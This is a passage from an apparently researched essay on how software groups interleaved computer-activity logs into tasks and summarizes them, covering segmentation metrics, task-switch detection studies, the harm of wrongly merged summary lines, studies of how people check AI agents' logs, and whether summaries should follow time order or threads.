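The nine-step summary contains no wrong merges, but its ARI is only 0.07. It joins only events 9 and 10, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 6%. Readers need precision and recall as well as the ARI to tell whether a summary wrongly merges tasks or wrongly splits them.

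The ARI also depends little on short threads. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, show that scores of this kind are averages over the individual groups, weighted by the number of pairs in each, which grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Suppose a log has two tasks of 100 actions each and a five-action detour, and the software separates the two tasks perfectly but puts the whole detour into one of them. One of the two steps in the summary is then a wrong merge, but the ARI is still 0.95, and recall is 100% because the detour's five actions stay together inside the wrong task.

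### Signs that the work has changed

Some cues show only that a person has moved on to something else. Others connect an action with earlier work, and a summarizer needs these to reassemble an interrupted task.

Pauses belong to the first kind, but they are unreliable. Only about 70% of the cuts that timeouts made in Jones and Klinkner's search logs fell on a real boundary. Timeouts miss quick switches between tasks, and they wrongly split a task when the person stops for a long time to think. A pause can also be a reason to join actions. Hu, Sumpter and colleagues (2026), in *ITO*, describe a browser extension that groups open pages by purpose. They suggest that a long idle period followed by a return to a page may mean that the person has resumed an earlier activity.

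Window or application changes reveal quick task switches that a timeout would miss, but researchers have interpreted them in opposite ways. One group assumed that people move between windows more often when they change tasks than while they work on one. Detectors based on that idea reached accuracies of 50% with six participants and 58% with ten (reviewed in Meyer, Satterfield and colleagues, 2020, *Detecting Developers' Task Switches and Types*). *SWISH* (Oliver, Thakkar and Ananda, 2006) instead treated frequent switching between two windows as a sign that they belong to the same task, and combined this with the words in window titles. On four hours of one person's work, its precision was 0.49 and its recall 0.72.

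Both assumptions are reasonable. People switch quickly when copying figures from a spreadsheet into an email, which is one task, and when clearing a list of small chores, which is several, so the rate of switching can't be used to tell the two cases apart. A switch between tasks within one program can also go unnoticed, as with cuts at screen changes.

Meyer and colleagues had better results with a classifier that used 109 features of how people use their computers. They watched 12 software developers for four hours each and asked another 13 to report their own task switches over about four workdays. The classifier detected switches with 84% accuracy, on average within 1.6 minutes of when they happened. Mouse and keyboard activity helped most, and the words in application names and window titles helped least.

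An error of 1.6 minutes is large for a summary. The recordings that Jiang and colleagues used contain about 1,280 mouse and keyboard actions per hour, so a cut that far off would put about 34 of them in the wrong step. A short detour could disappear entirely. Mouse and keyboard activity also doesn't show which task comes next. A person may type differently after leaving the sales report whether they are starting something new or returning to yesterday's expense claim.

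Recognizing the task is a separate problem, and it is difficult even with a list of the possible tasks. Satterfield, Fritz and Murphy, in *Identifying and Describing Information Seeking Tasks*, matched segments of developers' work to a known set of tasks with an average accuracy of 70.6%. Developers recognized the task from a visual description of a segment with 67.9% accuracy.

### Signs that actions belong together

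The choice of cue strongly affects how the ten-event log divides into threads. Suppose software joins any two events that share a cue, always joins the backup's events to each other because they come from the same program, and treats each connected set as a thread.

| What the events share | Pairs joined | Correct pairs | Precision | Recall | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program | 12 | 10 | 83% | 56% | 0.51 |
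| A file name | 13 | 13 | 100% | 72% | 0.76 |
| A file name, when the archive copies have the report's name | 28 | 13 | 46% | 72% | 0.15 |
| A file name or a person's name, when the manager who gets the report also sent the invitation | 24 | 18 | 75% | 100% | 0.74 |
| A transfer of data | 18 | 18 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| A transfer of data, when the log shows the backup copying the report | 36 | 18 | 50% | 100% | 0.29 |

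**Files and people.** A file name can connect actions across programs and interruptions of any length. In the example, it connects everything except sending the email, because that event may not mention the report. The cue fails when different tasks use the same file or when different files share a name, as with the archive copies, where a single misleading event joins the whole backup to the report.

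People's names are riskier, because one manager may be involved in most of what an employee does. Task Model Induction reduces this risk by instructing the language model to include only one to five identifiers in each task's profile and not to collect keywords. A longer list would make a task easier to recognize but would also make false matches more likely.

**Similar text** can connect actions that share no file, such as a web search for last year's sales and a correction to this year's report. This cue fails when different tasks use similar words, as two monthly reports would, or when one task uses several vocabularies. Researchers disagree about how useful it is. Window titles contributed little to the classifier built by Meyer and colleagues, whereas Hu and colleagues relied mainly on page titles and web addresses, with browsing behaviour as a supplement.

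The two systems did different jobs, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The classifier had to detect task switches, but a title may change many times within a task. Ito assigns each page to a group, and "flights to Kyoto" is good evidence that a page belongs in a group about a trip. Ito also uses a language model, which can recognize that two titles are related even when they share no words.

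**Data passed between actions.** Following a link from one page to another is weaker evidence of a connection than the copying and attaching that TaskTracer records. Both kinds of evidence miss anything a person retypes. Shared starting points cause false connections, because an inbox or a page of search results can lead to a dozen unrelated tasks. Someone can set the software to ignore these starting points, as they would have to for the backup in the last row of the table, but only if they know about them in advance.

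**A return to something unfinished** is the most direct evidence of a detour. If the report is still open after the person accepts the meeting, the next change to it probably continues the earlier work. An unsent email connects event 7 with event 9 in the same way. But the software needs a way to determine what counts as finished, which is difficult because people leave documents open for days, abandon drafts, and have several half-written emails at once.

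Ito checks for explicit signs of completion, such as a purchase confirmation, and for declining use of a group's pages. It then suggests closing or archiving the group, and the user can dismiss the suggestion. If the user later opens a page related to a group they have put away, Ito offers to restore the group. A summarizer working from an old log usually can't check with anyone, but it can use the actions that came next.

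Ito's users seem to find the combination of cues helpful. Twelve people used Ito, Chrome, and a browser with AI grouping on request. The median rating for how easy it was to tell which tabs belonged to which task was 6 for Ito, 3 for Chrome and 3.5 for the other browser. These ratings measure how clear the groups seemed to users, not how many pages Ito put in the wrong group.

### Window switches in successive and interleaved tasks

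Abela, Staff and Handschuh (2015), in *Automatic Task-Cluster Generation based on Document Switching and Revisitation*, tested how far window switches can go without any help from content. Their software, iDeTaCt, treats each document or web page as a point on a graph. The distance between two documents shrinks as the user switches between them:

distance = ¾ · (1 − (n/10)²)

Here *n* is the number of switches, up to ten. One switch gives a distance of 0.7425 and two give 0.72, which is the threshold for a strong link. A document with enough strong links becomes the core of a group, and the documents around it join the group. Abela and colleagues tried minimums of one and two strong links.

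In one study, students and staff at the University of Malta worked on three tasks: planning a holiday, answering questions about a research field, and finding two upcoming music events. One group finished each task before starting the next. Another group switched tasks when prompted by email, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3. Usable logs remained from six people in the first group and nine in the second.

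| | Successive tasks | Interleaved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Precision with one strong link | 100% for all participants | Below 100% in all cases but one |
| Precision with two strong links | 100% for all participants | 100% on all three tasks in 66% of cases |
| Average recall | From 36.5% to 70.7%, depending on the task, with one strong link | 50 to 60% for the best task |

Window switches were thus a very precise cue when people did one thing at a time. With interleaved tasks, the more lenient setting almost always mixed documents from different tasks. The stricter setting fixed this for about six of the nine participants, and for the others only one of the three tasks had a precision below 100%. However, the software captured fewer of each task's documents with the stricter setting.

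The precision figures are somewhat inflated. When iDeTaCt divided a task among several groups, Abela and colleagues scored only the group with the most documents from that task, so mistakes in the smaller groups didn't count. iDeTaCt did split some tasks into groups of two or three documents. Many participants also opened a series of pages and visited each only once, so the software had few repeated switches to use. Frequently revisited pages helped to keep documents grouped together.

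Brief detours would probably be harder to separate than the long blocks of work in this experiment. The software ignores the direction of a switch, so going from the sales report to the meeting invitation and back counts as two switches between the same windows, which is enough for a strong link. Even glancing at an unrelated message and returning to work can create one.

### Task Model Induction on spliced sessions

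Jiang and colleagues used their shuffled logs, which combined far more tasks, to test a method that reads the content of the work. Each log contained 2 to 15 different tasks, with one recorded session per task. They cut each session at random into two, three or four pieces and kept the events within each piece in their original order. They made three logs for every combination of task count and number of pieces per session, for a total of 126. The largest logs had 60 pieces.

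The ARI, 0.974 overall, fell only slightly as the number of pieces rose.

| Pieces per session | ARI | Average error in the number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.968 | 0.64 |

This is a strong result, because the application alone would have done little to separate these tasks. Of the 5,040 pairs of tasks that appeared together in a log, 96.7% shared an application, and 70.4% still did after excluding browsers and system utilities. To score above 0.9, the software must have relied mainly on other evidence, such as file names and subject matter.

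(The paper also says that 88.9% of the pairs belonged to the same professional domain. That can't be true of pairs, because the 15 tasks cover five domains. It is exactly the share of logs that contained at least one such pair, 112 out of 126.)

Some weaker results are hard to see in the averages. For eight tasks in two pieces each, the mean ARI across three logs was 0.920, with a standard deviation of 0.113. Since the maximum score is 1, two logs must have scored almost perfectly and the third about 0.76. For 13 tasks in three pieces, the software miscounted the tasks by an average of 2.33.

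Some features of the test made it easier than real work. Each piece had at least ten activities, so the design inserted no brief detours. A method that absorbed every five-action interruption into the surrounding task could therefore still have scored well. The ten-activity minimum also gave the software plenty of evidence about each piece.

Splicing sessions together may also have left clues to which actions belong together. Several people made the original recordings, so different tasks in one log could show different user names, folders and desktop layouts. Someone alternating between two reports on one computer leaves no such clues. And some of the logs may have had little interleaving, because if you cut two sessions into two pieces each and shuffle them, a third of the possible orders put each session's pieces side by side.

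In one respect, though, the test was harder than real work, because shuffling could put the end of a task before its beginning. The software's input might show someone sending a report before it showed them writing it. That makes a return to unfinished work a weaker cue. The high scores suggest that names and subject matter can often make up for this, at least when each piece is long.

### What the software got wrong

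Jiang and colleagues manually examined 1,000 of the software's decisions about whether the task had changed, to find out where the errors came from. They say this produced 1,107 labels because one decision can involve several tasks, but the counts in their table add up to only 1,000, and the percentages are based on that total.

| Result | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or not relevant to a type of failure | 871 | 87.1% |
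| A phase of a task treated as a separate task | 68 | 6.8% |
| The screen recorder's own operations treated as a task | 25 | 2.5% |
| Confusion between tasks that shared a workspace | 24 | 2.4% |
| Other errors | 12 | 1.2% |

The most common error was splitting one task into several, for example by treating cleaning a dataset and analysing it as separate tasks. This is partly a disagreement about how broad a task should be, and someone who wanted a detailed summary might prefer two separate lines. In a third of these cases, the user had actually switched to something personal, so the software was right to separate the activities, but the test counted the whole session as one task and scored the split as an error.

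Shared workspaces caused the errors most likely to produce wrong merges. Two data analysis tasks might use the same notebook, or two design tasks might both use Figma, a drawing program, and the shared file or program then links work that should be kept separate. Jiang and colleagues suggest paying more attention to unique identifiers within the workspace and to what is on the screen. This would help if the two tasks used different parts of a notebook, but less if both changed the same table.

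This table doesn't show wrong merges within a single activity. Task Model Induction assigns whole activities to tasks, and the ARI compares those assignments. If an activity already contains work on two tasks, no assignment can be completely right, and the ARI can't capture the mixture.

Jiang and colleagues looked for such errors separately when they traced failures through their task models of the 38 original recordings. They used 1,535 judgments of individual parts of the models and examined 120 failures by hand. Mistakes in forming activities affected about 6% of the goals, or roughly one goal per session.

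Later stages never split these activities further, so the contiguity assumption remains at the lowest level, where a brief detour is easiest to miss. Starting with smaller units, such as the tool calls in agent logs, would reduce this problem.

Ito's smallest unit is a page, which works for most browsing but not for an inbox that someone uses for three tasks. One advantage of Ito over Task Model Induction is that it can split a group after creating it.

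### The price of separating too eagerly

A cautious summarizer could start with very small pieces and join them only when the evidence is strong. Joining two pieces that share a purpose is easier than undoing a wrong merge, which requires noticing the mistake and then deciding where each action belongs. Task Model Induction can join pieces but can't undo a wrong merge, so its early stages should probably keep pieces separate when the evidence is unclear.

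Cutting a log too finely can also cause wrong merges, though, because each piece contains less evidence and the software has more pairs to compare. "Save" or "paste" could belong to almost any task, whereas a few minutes of editing usually reveals which report the person was working on. A log cut into 100 pieces has 4,950 pairs. If most of those pairs are unrelated and the software wrongly matches just 1% of them, it creates nearly 50 false links. Under the rule that connected pieces form one thread, a few of those links could merge most of the log.

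If the software avoids wrong merges by leaving uncertain pieces separate, the summary fills up with fragments. Meyer and colleagues describe an industrial test with six developers in which a detector found many more task switches than the developers reported, with an error of more than 70%. A summary based on those switches would present one morning's work as a series of unrelated jobs. Users also lose patience with grouping mistakes, and earlier studies that Hu and colleagues cite found that the effort of correcting groups can outweigh their benefit.

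The two settings of iDeTaCt show the same trade-off on a small scale. Requiring more links between documents prevented many wrong merges but left more documents out. The stricter setting was clearly safer for interleaved tasks, but for successive tasks it only lost documents, because the lenient setting already had perfect precision and higher recall. A summarizer could therefore require more evidence before joining actions when a log shows signs of several active tasks, and leave an action unassigned when the cues conflict.

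## What a wrong merge does to the reader's understanding

How cautious a summarizer should be depends on how much harm a wrong merge does. A vague line or an unassigned action slows the reader down, but a wrong merge can leave them confident of something false, and they may act on it. The invented two-step summary of the ten-event log could produce at least five false beliefs, and each could spoil a different decision.

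### Five false beliefs

The line "Updated the sales report and removed its old copies" wrongly suggests that the copies were removed because of the update. A reader who wants to keep last month's version might decide to save future reports under a new name, but the backup would delete the old copies anyway.

The summary "Accepted the meeting and sent the report for it" wrongly says that the report was for the meeting. If the organizer later cancels the meeting, the reader may tell the recipient to ignore the email, even though the recipient needs the report for something else. The reader may also assume that everyone at the meeting already has the report, and so not send it to them.

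The first line also names the wrong actor. If an AI agent did the work on the report, its supervisor might respond to the missing copies by taking away the agent's permission to delete files, but the backup would keep deleting them. Undoing the agent's changes would restore the wrong totals but not the copies. The supervisor would probably also ask the wrong person for an explanation, instead of whoever set the backup's schedule.

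A merged step can also mislead the reader about duration. If the two steps took 40 and 20 minutes, a reader may conclude that the report takes an hour, even though some of that hour was spent on the meeting. The reader may then use that figure to plan next month's work or decide whether to automate the report. The summary also assigns no time to the backup, which ran from event 2 to event 8.

*Discovering Business Process Simulation Models in the Presence of Multitasking* (2020) deals with a similar error in records of office work. When someone has several tasks open, the time from a task's start to its end overstates the work on it, so the paper proposes dividing each stretch of time among the tasks that overlap in it. In one example, three tasks overlap for 20 minutes, and equal shares would give each less than seven minutes. This makes sense when one person divides their attention among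 the tasks, but a backup should get no share of the time because it takes none of the person's attention.

The last false belief is that a task has finished when it has only paused or moved out of view. The first line is in the past tense, as if everything in it had ended by event 5, but the backup was still running. Someone who shut down the computer then could end up with an incomplete backup. Someone who reads the summary only halfway through could also think the report was complete after event 5, when nobody had sent it yet.

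Some of these beliefs make others easier to accept. Once the reader thinks the agent deleted the copies, tidying up after an update seems an obvious reason.

### Whether language models mix threads

No published experiment appears to have compared what people believe after reading correct and wrongly merged summaries of the same log. The closest studies cover parts of the problem, such as whether language models mix tasks when they summarize and whether people notice mistakes in accounts of an agent's work.

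Jiang and colleagues state that language models' summaries blend concurrent tasks, but they don't test this claim separately. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *FOCAL*, which describes a system that summarizes desktop activity. They assembled 100 short sessions in which a creative task, such as editing a video, is interrupted by YouTube browsing and then resumes. A language model sorts the actions into tasks using only application names and window titles, and picks out the screenshots worth examining. Another stage describes each of those screenshots, using earlier descriptions as context. One version of the system takes this context from every task in the session, while the other takes it only from the task that the screenshot belongs to.

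To score the summaries, a judge model takes a list of facts about each task and counts those that appear under the right task (*c*), those that appear under the wrong task (*w*), and those that are missing (*m*). Then

key information recall = *c* / (*c* + 2*w* + *m*).

A misplaced fact therefore counts twice as much as a missing one. Yin and colleagues also tested a simpler version that describes each screenshot without context, then summarizes all the descriptions at the end.

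| Version | Sessions with the right number of tasks | Key information recall |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 3% | 0.53 |
| Context from all tasks | 80% | 0.30 |
| Context from the same task | 81% | 0.80 |

The bottom two rows differ only in the context, so this is good evidence that material from one task can spoil a model's account of another. Yin and colleagues don't report how many facts were misplaced and how many were missing, but the formula limits how many could be in the right place. At a score of 0.30, it is between 30% (if all the other facts are missing) and 46% (if they are all misplaced). At a score of 0.80, it is between 80% and 89%. Sharing context across tasks therefore reduced the share of correctly placed facts by at least 34 percentage points.

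The 3% in the top row probably reflects fragmentation rather than mixing. In the paper's worked example, which comes from a different set of sessions, the version with no context cuts three tasks into many short pieces.

That second set contains 320 sessions with two to four tasks each, and its results are less clear. Recall was 0.42 with shared context and 0.61 with separate context. But when the system examined every screenshot instead of a selection, shared context scored 0.66, the highest score. Examining more screenshots may make up for the mixing, although GPT-5 rated those summaries lower overall than the ones with separate context (3.47 out of 5, against 4.16). Yin and colleagues don't report this version for the interrupted sessions. They also used only one language model, Qwen3 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, so the results don't show how often the largest current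 models would mix the same tasks.

BERTScore, a more common way of scoring summaries, would not have revealed the problem. It measures how similar a summary's wording is to that of a reference summary, so a summary can score well with nearly all the right words under the wrong tasks. On the 320 sessions, the version with no context had a recall of only 0.38, but its BERTScore (0.866) was slightly higher than that of the version with separate context (0.857).

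This limits what older experiments on mixed text can show, because they also scored wording. *A Hierarchical Decoder with Three-level Hierarchical Attention* (Karn, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shuffled together sentences from several medical abstracts and trained models to write each abstract's title. The score is roughly the percentage of words in the real titles that the model reproduced.

| Model and input | Sentences sorted by abstract | Sentences mixed |
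|---|---|---|
| Standard model, two abstracts | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Standard model, two to five abstracts | 37.9 | 32.5 |
| Model that writes one title per thread, two to five abstracts | 39.1 | 37.1 |

Mixing two abstracts hardly affected the scores, but mixing up to five did, at least for the standard model. The scores don't show whether a model attributed a caffeine study's result to a walking study. In a follow-up, *Few-Shot Learning of an Interleaved Text Summarization Model*, Karn, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out that when the text is sorted first, mistakes in the sorting carry over into the summary. Their one-stage model outperformed a two-stage system by 22% on meeting transcripts.

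The notes that AI agents keep for their own use have a related problem. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent worked through 15 tasks while a language model condensed its experience into lessons. A combined set of notes accumulated overgeneralized lessons about five times as fast as notes on one task at a time. Condensing tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. A summary of a log could similarly lose the fact that a deletion belonged to the backup. The experiment is only indirect evidence of this, because its tasks came one after another and its notes were for an agent rather than for people.

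To invent a cause, a model also has to assume that because one event followed another, the first caused the second. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) reports that Llama 2 models trained on statements about which of two events came first identified the earlier event as the cause more often than chance. Larger models made this mistake more often, although further training could correct it. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) reports high levels of false causal inference in GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All of these models are now old, and neither paper used action logs, so this is evidence that language models can make the error, but not that current ones often do.

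### Whether readers notice

A false line does little harm if readers catch it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 participants, of how well people check the work of a web-browsing agent.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. The interface listed the agent's actions and summarized each group of them. Excluding runs that ended in technical errors or ran out of time, the agent got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to an online cart, five of ten attempts to collect a set of recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare ticket prices for an aquarium.

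In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, although the agent had added only two. This is the nearest thing to a direct observation of someone accepting a false line about an agent's actions, but the line gave a false count rather than a false connection. The participants were also multitasking, but each task had its own log, so the logs weren't interleaved.

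The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart, which focused on the overall process. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. Readers could miss a wrong merge for the same reason, because removing old copies after updating a report sounds reasonable.

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their judgments were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were about 0.85 standard deviations more confident than people using the old display that the agent was right. This estimate is rough because the study had only 12 participants, but it suggests that a display can make people more confident in their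 mistakes without making their judgments much more accurate.

People also rarely check a whole log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rough judgment, and a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on. Spot-checking can catch an event that never happened, but it works badly for wrong merges. A reader who checks the deletion at event 4 will find that it took place, which seems to confirm the summary line.

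A direct test would be fairly easy to run. The user study in *AgentGUI* used 14 or 15 questions about each agent run, covering what the agent did, where the time went, what files it produced and what went wrong. Two people saw each run in each of the two displays. Researchers could do the same with interleaved logs, giving half of the readers a correct summary and the other half a wrongly merged one. The questions could cover who deleted the archive copies, whether the backup had finished when the person saved the report, and how sure the readers were of their answers. Testing both people who had done the work and people who hadn't would show whether knowing the work prevents false beliefs.

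### How people read sequences of events

Research on stories gives some reason to think it might. In 1978, the psychologist Jean Mandler had people recall stories in which two episodes alternated, and they tended to put each episode back together. *Narrative coherence warps the timeline* describes three newer experiments with picture stories that had several subplots. In one, 39 people recalled the stories freely and tended to recall related events one after the other, even when other events had come between them. In all three, people remembered stories with connected events better than stories with unrelated ones, however far apart the events were.

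The effect may also grow as people forget details. When 201 people read a short story with its events scrambled, those tested later, up to a week afterward, remembered the events in an order closer to a coherent version they had never seen.

These findings give a reason to worry less about wrong merges, because readers who know the work may untangle a merged step themselves. Someone who spent the morning on the sales report knows that they didn't delete anything, and may remember that the backup runs at that time. Such readers may prefer a short summary with an occasional mistake to a longer one that keeps everything separate.

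But the people in the story experiments could regroup the events because they had seen every one. Someone who reads "removed its old copies" sees only a conclusion. Knowing the work also helps less when an agent did it while its supervisor was busy elsewhere, which is when people most need a summary. The same preference for coherence could also make a reader who has forgotten the details more convinced of a wrong merge, because a report and its old copies form a better story than a report and an unrelated backup.

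Closeness in time also matters. In an experiment by Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson (1989), people judged how strongly pressing a key caused a triangle to light up on a screen. Pressing the key made the triangle much more likely to light up, but people no longer detected the connection if the triangle lit up more than about two seconds later. Other researchers have replicated this result many times.

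The experiment showed that a delay can hide a real cause. This supports the point that people use closeness in time as evidence of a cause, so a summary that removes the gap between two events removes a clue that they were unrelated. The experiment didn't show that closeness makes people see a cause that isn't there, or that readers will see one wherever a summary puts two events side by side. Its participants also watched the events happen and could press the key again to see what it did, while a reader gets one sentence, usually with no times in it, about events that may have been minutes apart.

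Prior knowledge can change how people use this evidence. Research by Buehner and May (2003), in *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*, suggests that the effect of a delay depends on how long people expect the cause to take. A reader who knows that the backup clears its archive at a fixed time has a good explanation for the deletion, even if the person corrected the report seconds earlier. A reader who doesn't know about the schedule is more likely to connect the deletion to the correction.

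### Collapsed output in Claude Code

In early 2026, Claude Code began to collapse the agent's file reads into lines such as "Read 3 files". Some users objected because they wanted to see the file names again. The lines were accurate but left out detail, so the dispute was not about wrong merges. It is still useful evidence of how people use the details of a log.

One user wrote that seeing the file names had often shown them when to interrupt the agent and give it more context, which saved thousands of tokens. Another asked what useful information "Read 4 files" gave anyone. A chief technology officer explained that, in a large codebase, files containing the word "payment" may belong to different parts of the business. The officer wanted to see the names for the first few seconds to make sure the agent was looking in the right place, and then move on to other work.

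Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code and posts as bcherny, replied that long runs overwhelm readers. When Anthropic released the program, the agent could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong. By the time of the dispute, he said, it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and produced far more output than a terminal window can comfortably show. His team had used the new display for more than a month before releasing it, and he said most users preferred it, though he gave no figures. He conceded that "we missed the mark for a subset of our users". The team changed verbose mode to show the file paths without the other details.

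Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made similar complaints. In the forum thread *New version hides agent tool call details in defiance of setting* (2026), they objected to a line reading "Explored N tools", which replaced individual reads and searches. A Cursor staff member mistakenly told them that calls to outside tools stayed visible, and later admitted that the program included those calls in the same line.

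In another thread, *Not being able to see what the agent is doing*, abdoomalik wrote that the agent started almost half of all requests with a wrong assumption, and that watching its steps had made it possible to stop the mistake before it spread. A setting that restored more detail resolved the complaint. People who post on forums are probably more bothered than most, so these threads can't show how many users need the detail.

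They do show that people who know the work still need details to apply that knowledge to. These users could recognize a wrong turn from a file name, but not after the names disappeared. A reader would need similar details to separate the tasks in a merged step. "Read 3 files" at least makes it obvious that details are missing, and a reader can open the line to see them. But "Updated the sales report and removed its old copies" looks complete, so even a reader who knows the work well may not think to check it.

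## Whether a summary should follow time or threads

Software that has sorted every action into the right thread still has to choose an order for the summary. It can describe the actions chronologically, switching between tasks as they alternate in the log, or describe one thread in full before starting the next. Either order can mislead the reader.

### What the clock shows

Consider a variant of the ten-event log in which the backup gets in the way of the report:

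| Event | Time | What happens | Thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00 | Open the sales report | Report |
| 2 | 9:05 | A backup starts | Backup |
| 3 | 9:10 | Correct the totals | Report |
| 4 | 9:12 | The backup locks the report and copies it | Backup |
| 5 | 9:13 | Try to save the report, but the save fails | Report |
| 6 | 9:14 | Accept a meeting invitation | Meeting |
| 7 | 9:25 | The backup finishes and unlocks the report | Backup |
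| 8 | 9:26 | Save the report | Report |
| 9 | 9:28 | Email the report | Report |
| 10 | 9:30 | Close the report | Report |

A thread-by-thread summary might be:

- Report: "Corrected the totals, saved the report on the second attempt, and emailed it."
- Backup: "Copied the sales report and finished normally."
- Meeting: "Accepted an invitation."

Every line is true and none mixes threads, though the reader can't tell why the first save failed, and might blame the spreadsheet program. They would probably also assume that the backup contains the corrected report. But the backup copied the file before the person saved the corrections, so anyone who restores the report from it will get the old totals. A reader who sees the events in order can work out why the save failed and which version the backup contains.

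Time order is often the only evidence that one thread influenced another. *AgentTrails* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing agents' tool calls, notes that logs of agent runs are usually chronological and rarely link an action explicitly to the earlier actions it depended on. But the order doesn't prove influence. The person accepted the invitation a minute after the save failed, perhaps to fill the time while the file was unavailable or because the invitation had just arrived. The evidence that the backup caused the failed save is much stronger, because event 4 names the locked file.

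If the software has detected that one task affected another, a thread summary can include the effect, as in "saved the report 13 minutes late because the backup had locked it." The advantage of time order is that readers may notice effects the software missed.

Software can also look for likely influences between tasks before the work begins. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for developers who run several coding agents at once. A language model reads the planned tasks and flags any that would change the same file or need another task's output. The tool then recommends an order that avoids the conflicts. A summary of the finished work could mark the same two relations between threads.

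### What threads show

People who delegate work mostly want to know whether each task is finished, what it produced, and whether it needs anything from them. A thread summary puts this information in one place. In a chronological list, the latest update on a task could be anywhere, and finding it takes longer as the number of threads grows. If 20 subagents, each working on a different task, produce entries at the same rate, 19 of every 20 entries are irrelevant to a reader checking on one task.

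*From Watching to Steering* (2026) provides some evidence for dividing up the timeline. It presents VibeTrace, a display that gives each subtask or subagent its own card instead of showing an agent's whole run as one sequence. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded coding sessions, five questions using VibeTrace and five using the ordinary log display of OpenCode, a coding agent. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with OpenCode's display, and took 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace instead of 100.

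The cards may not explain much of this improvement. VibeTrace also uses icons for different kinds of action, draws arrows between dependent actions, and highlights failures in red, which must have helped with the questions about finding errors. A fair test of time order against thread order would keep the rest of the display the same, and no published study appears to have done this.

### Four versions of the ten-event log

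A display can combine both orders by grouping events by thread and showing when each one happened. To compare the options, suppose the original ten-event log, without the lock, covers an hour.

The shortest version has one line per thread, with its time spans:

- **Sales report, 9:00–9:42 and 9:45–10:00:** corrected the totals, then saved, emailed and closed the report.
- **Backup, 9:05–9:50:** deleted old archive copies and finished.
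- **Meeting, 9:42–9:45:** accepted an invitation.

The spans show that the backup overlapped with both other tasks and that work on the report paused while the person dealt with the meeting. The backup caused no pause because the person could keep working while it ran.

Parallel lanes give each thread a row on a shared time axis:

| | 9:00 | 9:05 | 9:10 | 9:20 | 9:40 | 9:42 | 9:45 | 9:50 | 9:55 | 10:00 |
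|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Open | | Correct | | Save | | Attach | | Send | Close |
| Backup | | Start | | Delete old copies | | | | Finish | | |
| Meeting | | | | | | Accept | | | | |

With lanes, you can read across for one task or down for one moment. In the variant with the lock, an arrow from the backup's lane to the failed save would show the influence directly. But lanes take up a lot of space, since most of the cells are empty even with three threads. Lanes also help only if each one represents a task. *Agent ATO* (2026) shows a coding agent's run as one overall timeline and four filtered ones, for discovery, reading, writing and execution. This helps readers compare how an agent works on different attempts, but two tasks that both involve writing would share a lane.

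Nested rows place the actions under whatever started them. The log would have to include this information, or the software would have to infer it:

- Request to finish and send the sales report
  - Correct and save the report (events 1, 3 and 5)
  - Email and close it (events 7, 9 and 10)
- Backup schedule
  - Delete old copies and finish (events 2, 4 and 8)
- Incoming invitation
  - Accept the meeting (event 6)

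This version explains why each action happened, and readers can collapse the parts they don't need. VibeTrace is similar, with a tab for each user request and cards inside it. In one of the paper's cases, a developer asked an agent to compare two designs for a chat interface, and the display showed a branch for each design. The second branch contained three failures. The developer opened them and found that the first, a web search limit, had done no lasting harm. The summary at the end of the run showed that the other two happened because the agent lacked the tool for writing files, so it never produced the page he wanted.

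A nested display has to include every level. *Can we see what an agent's sub-agents are doing?*, an informal analysis of one computer's Claude Code logs, describes a session with three subagents that started seven more. A display built from only the main transcript would have shown just the first three.

The last version is a single narrative that marks each interruption and return:

> The user opened the sales report and corrected the totals. Meanwhile, a scheduled backup deleted old archive copies. After saving the report, the user accepted a meeting invitation, then returned to the report and attached it to an email. The backup finished before the user sent the email and closed the report.

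The four versions have different weaknesses:

| Form | Order across threads | State of each task | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line per thread | Only as precise as the time spans | Clear | Hides influences that the line doesn't mention |
| Parallel lanes | Clear | Clear if the end of each lane is visible | Needs a lot of space |
| Nested rows | Unclear unless the rows include times | Clear | One request may cover several tasks |
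| Narrative | Clear if the text marks it | Scattered through the text | Hard to follow with many switches |

One line per thread is probably the best default for a short summary, with lanes available when the reader needs to find out why something went wrong.

### Interruptions and returns in a narrative

*Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (Grosz and Sidner, 1986) explains how people cope with interruptions in conversation. It divides a conversation into segments, each with its own purpose. A purpose may be part of a larger one, or people may have to achieve it before another. The paper models the participants' attention separately, as a stack. When a segment starts, its purpose and the things it mentions go on top. When it ends, they come off, and attention returns to whatever was underneath.

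In one example, a speaker says that John left some groceries, interrupts herself to tell the children to stop what they are doing, and then says she put "them" away. Listeners know she means the groceries because the remark to the children is no longer on the stack.

Grosz and Sidner distinguish three kinds of interruption, and computer work has plausible equivalents for all of them:

| Kind | Relation to the interrupted segment | Typical phrases | Possible equivalent in a log |
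|---|---|---|---|
| True interruption | An unrelated purpose | "Excuse me", "I must interrupt" | Accepting the meeting |
| Flashback | Supplies something that should have come first | "Oops, I forgot" | Correcting another total after attaching the report |
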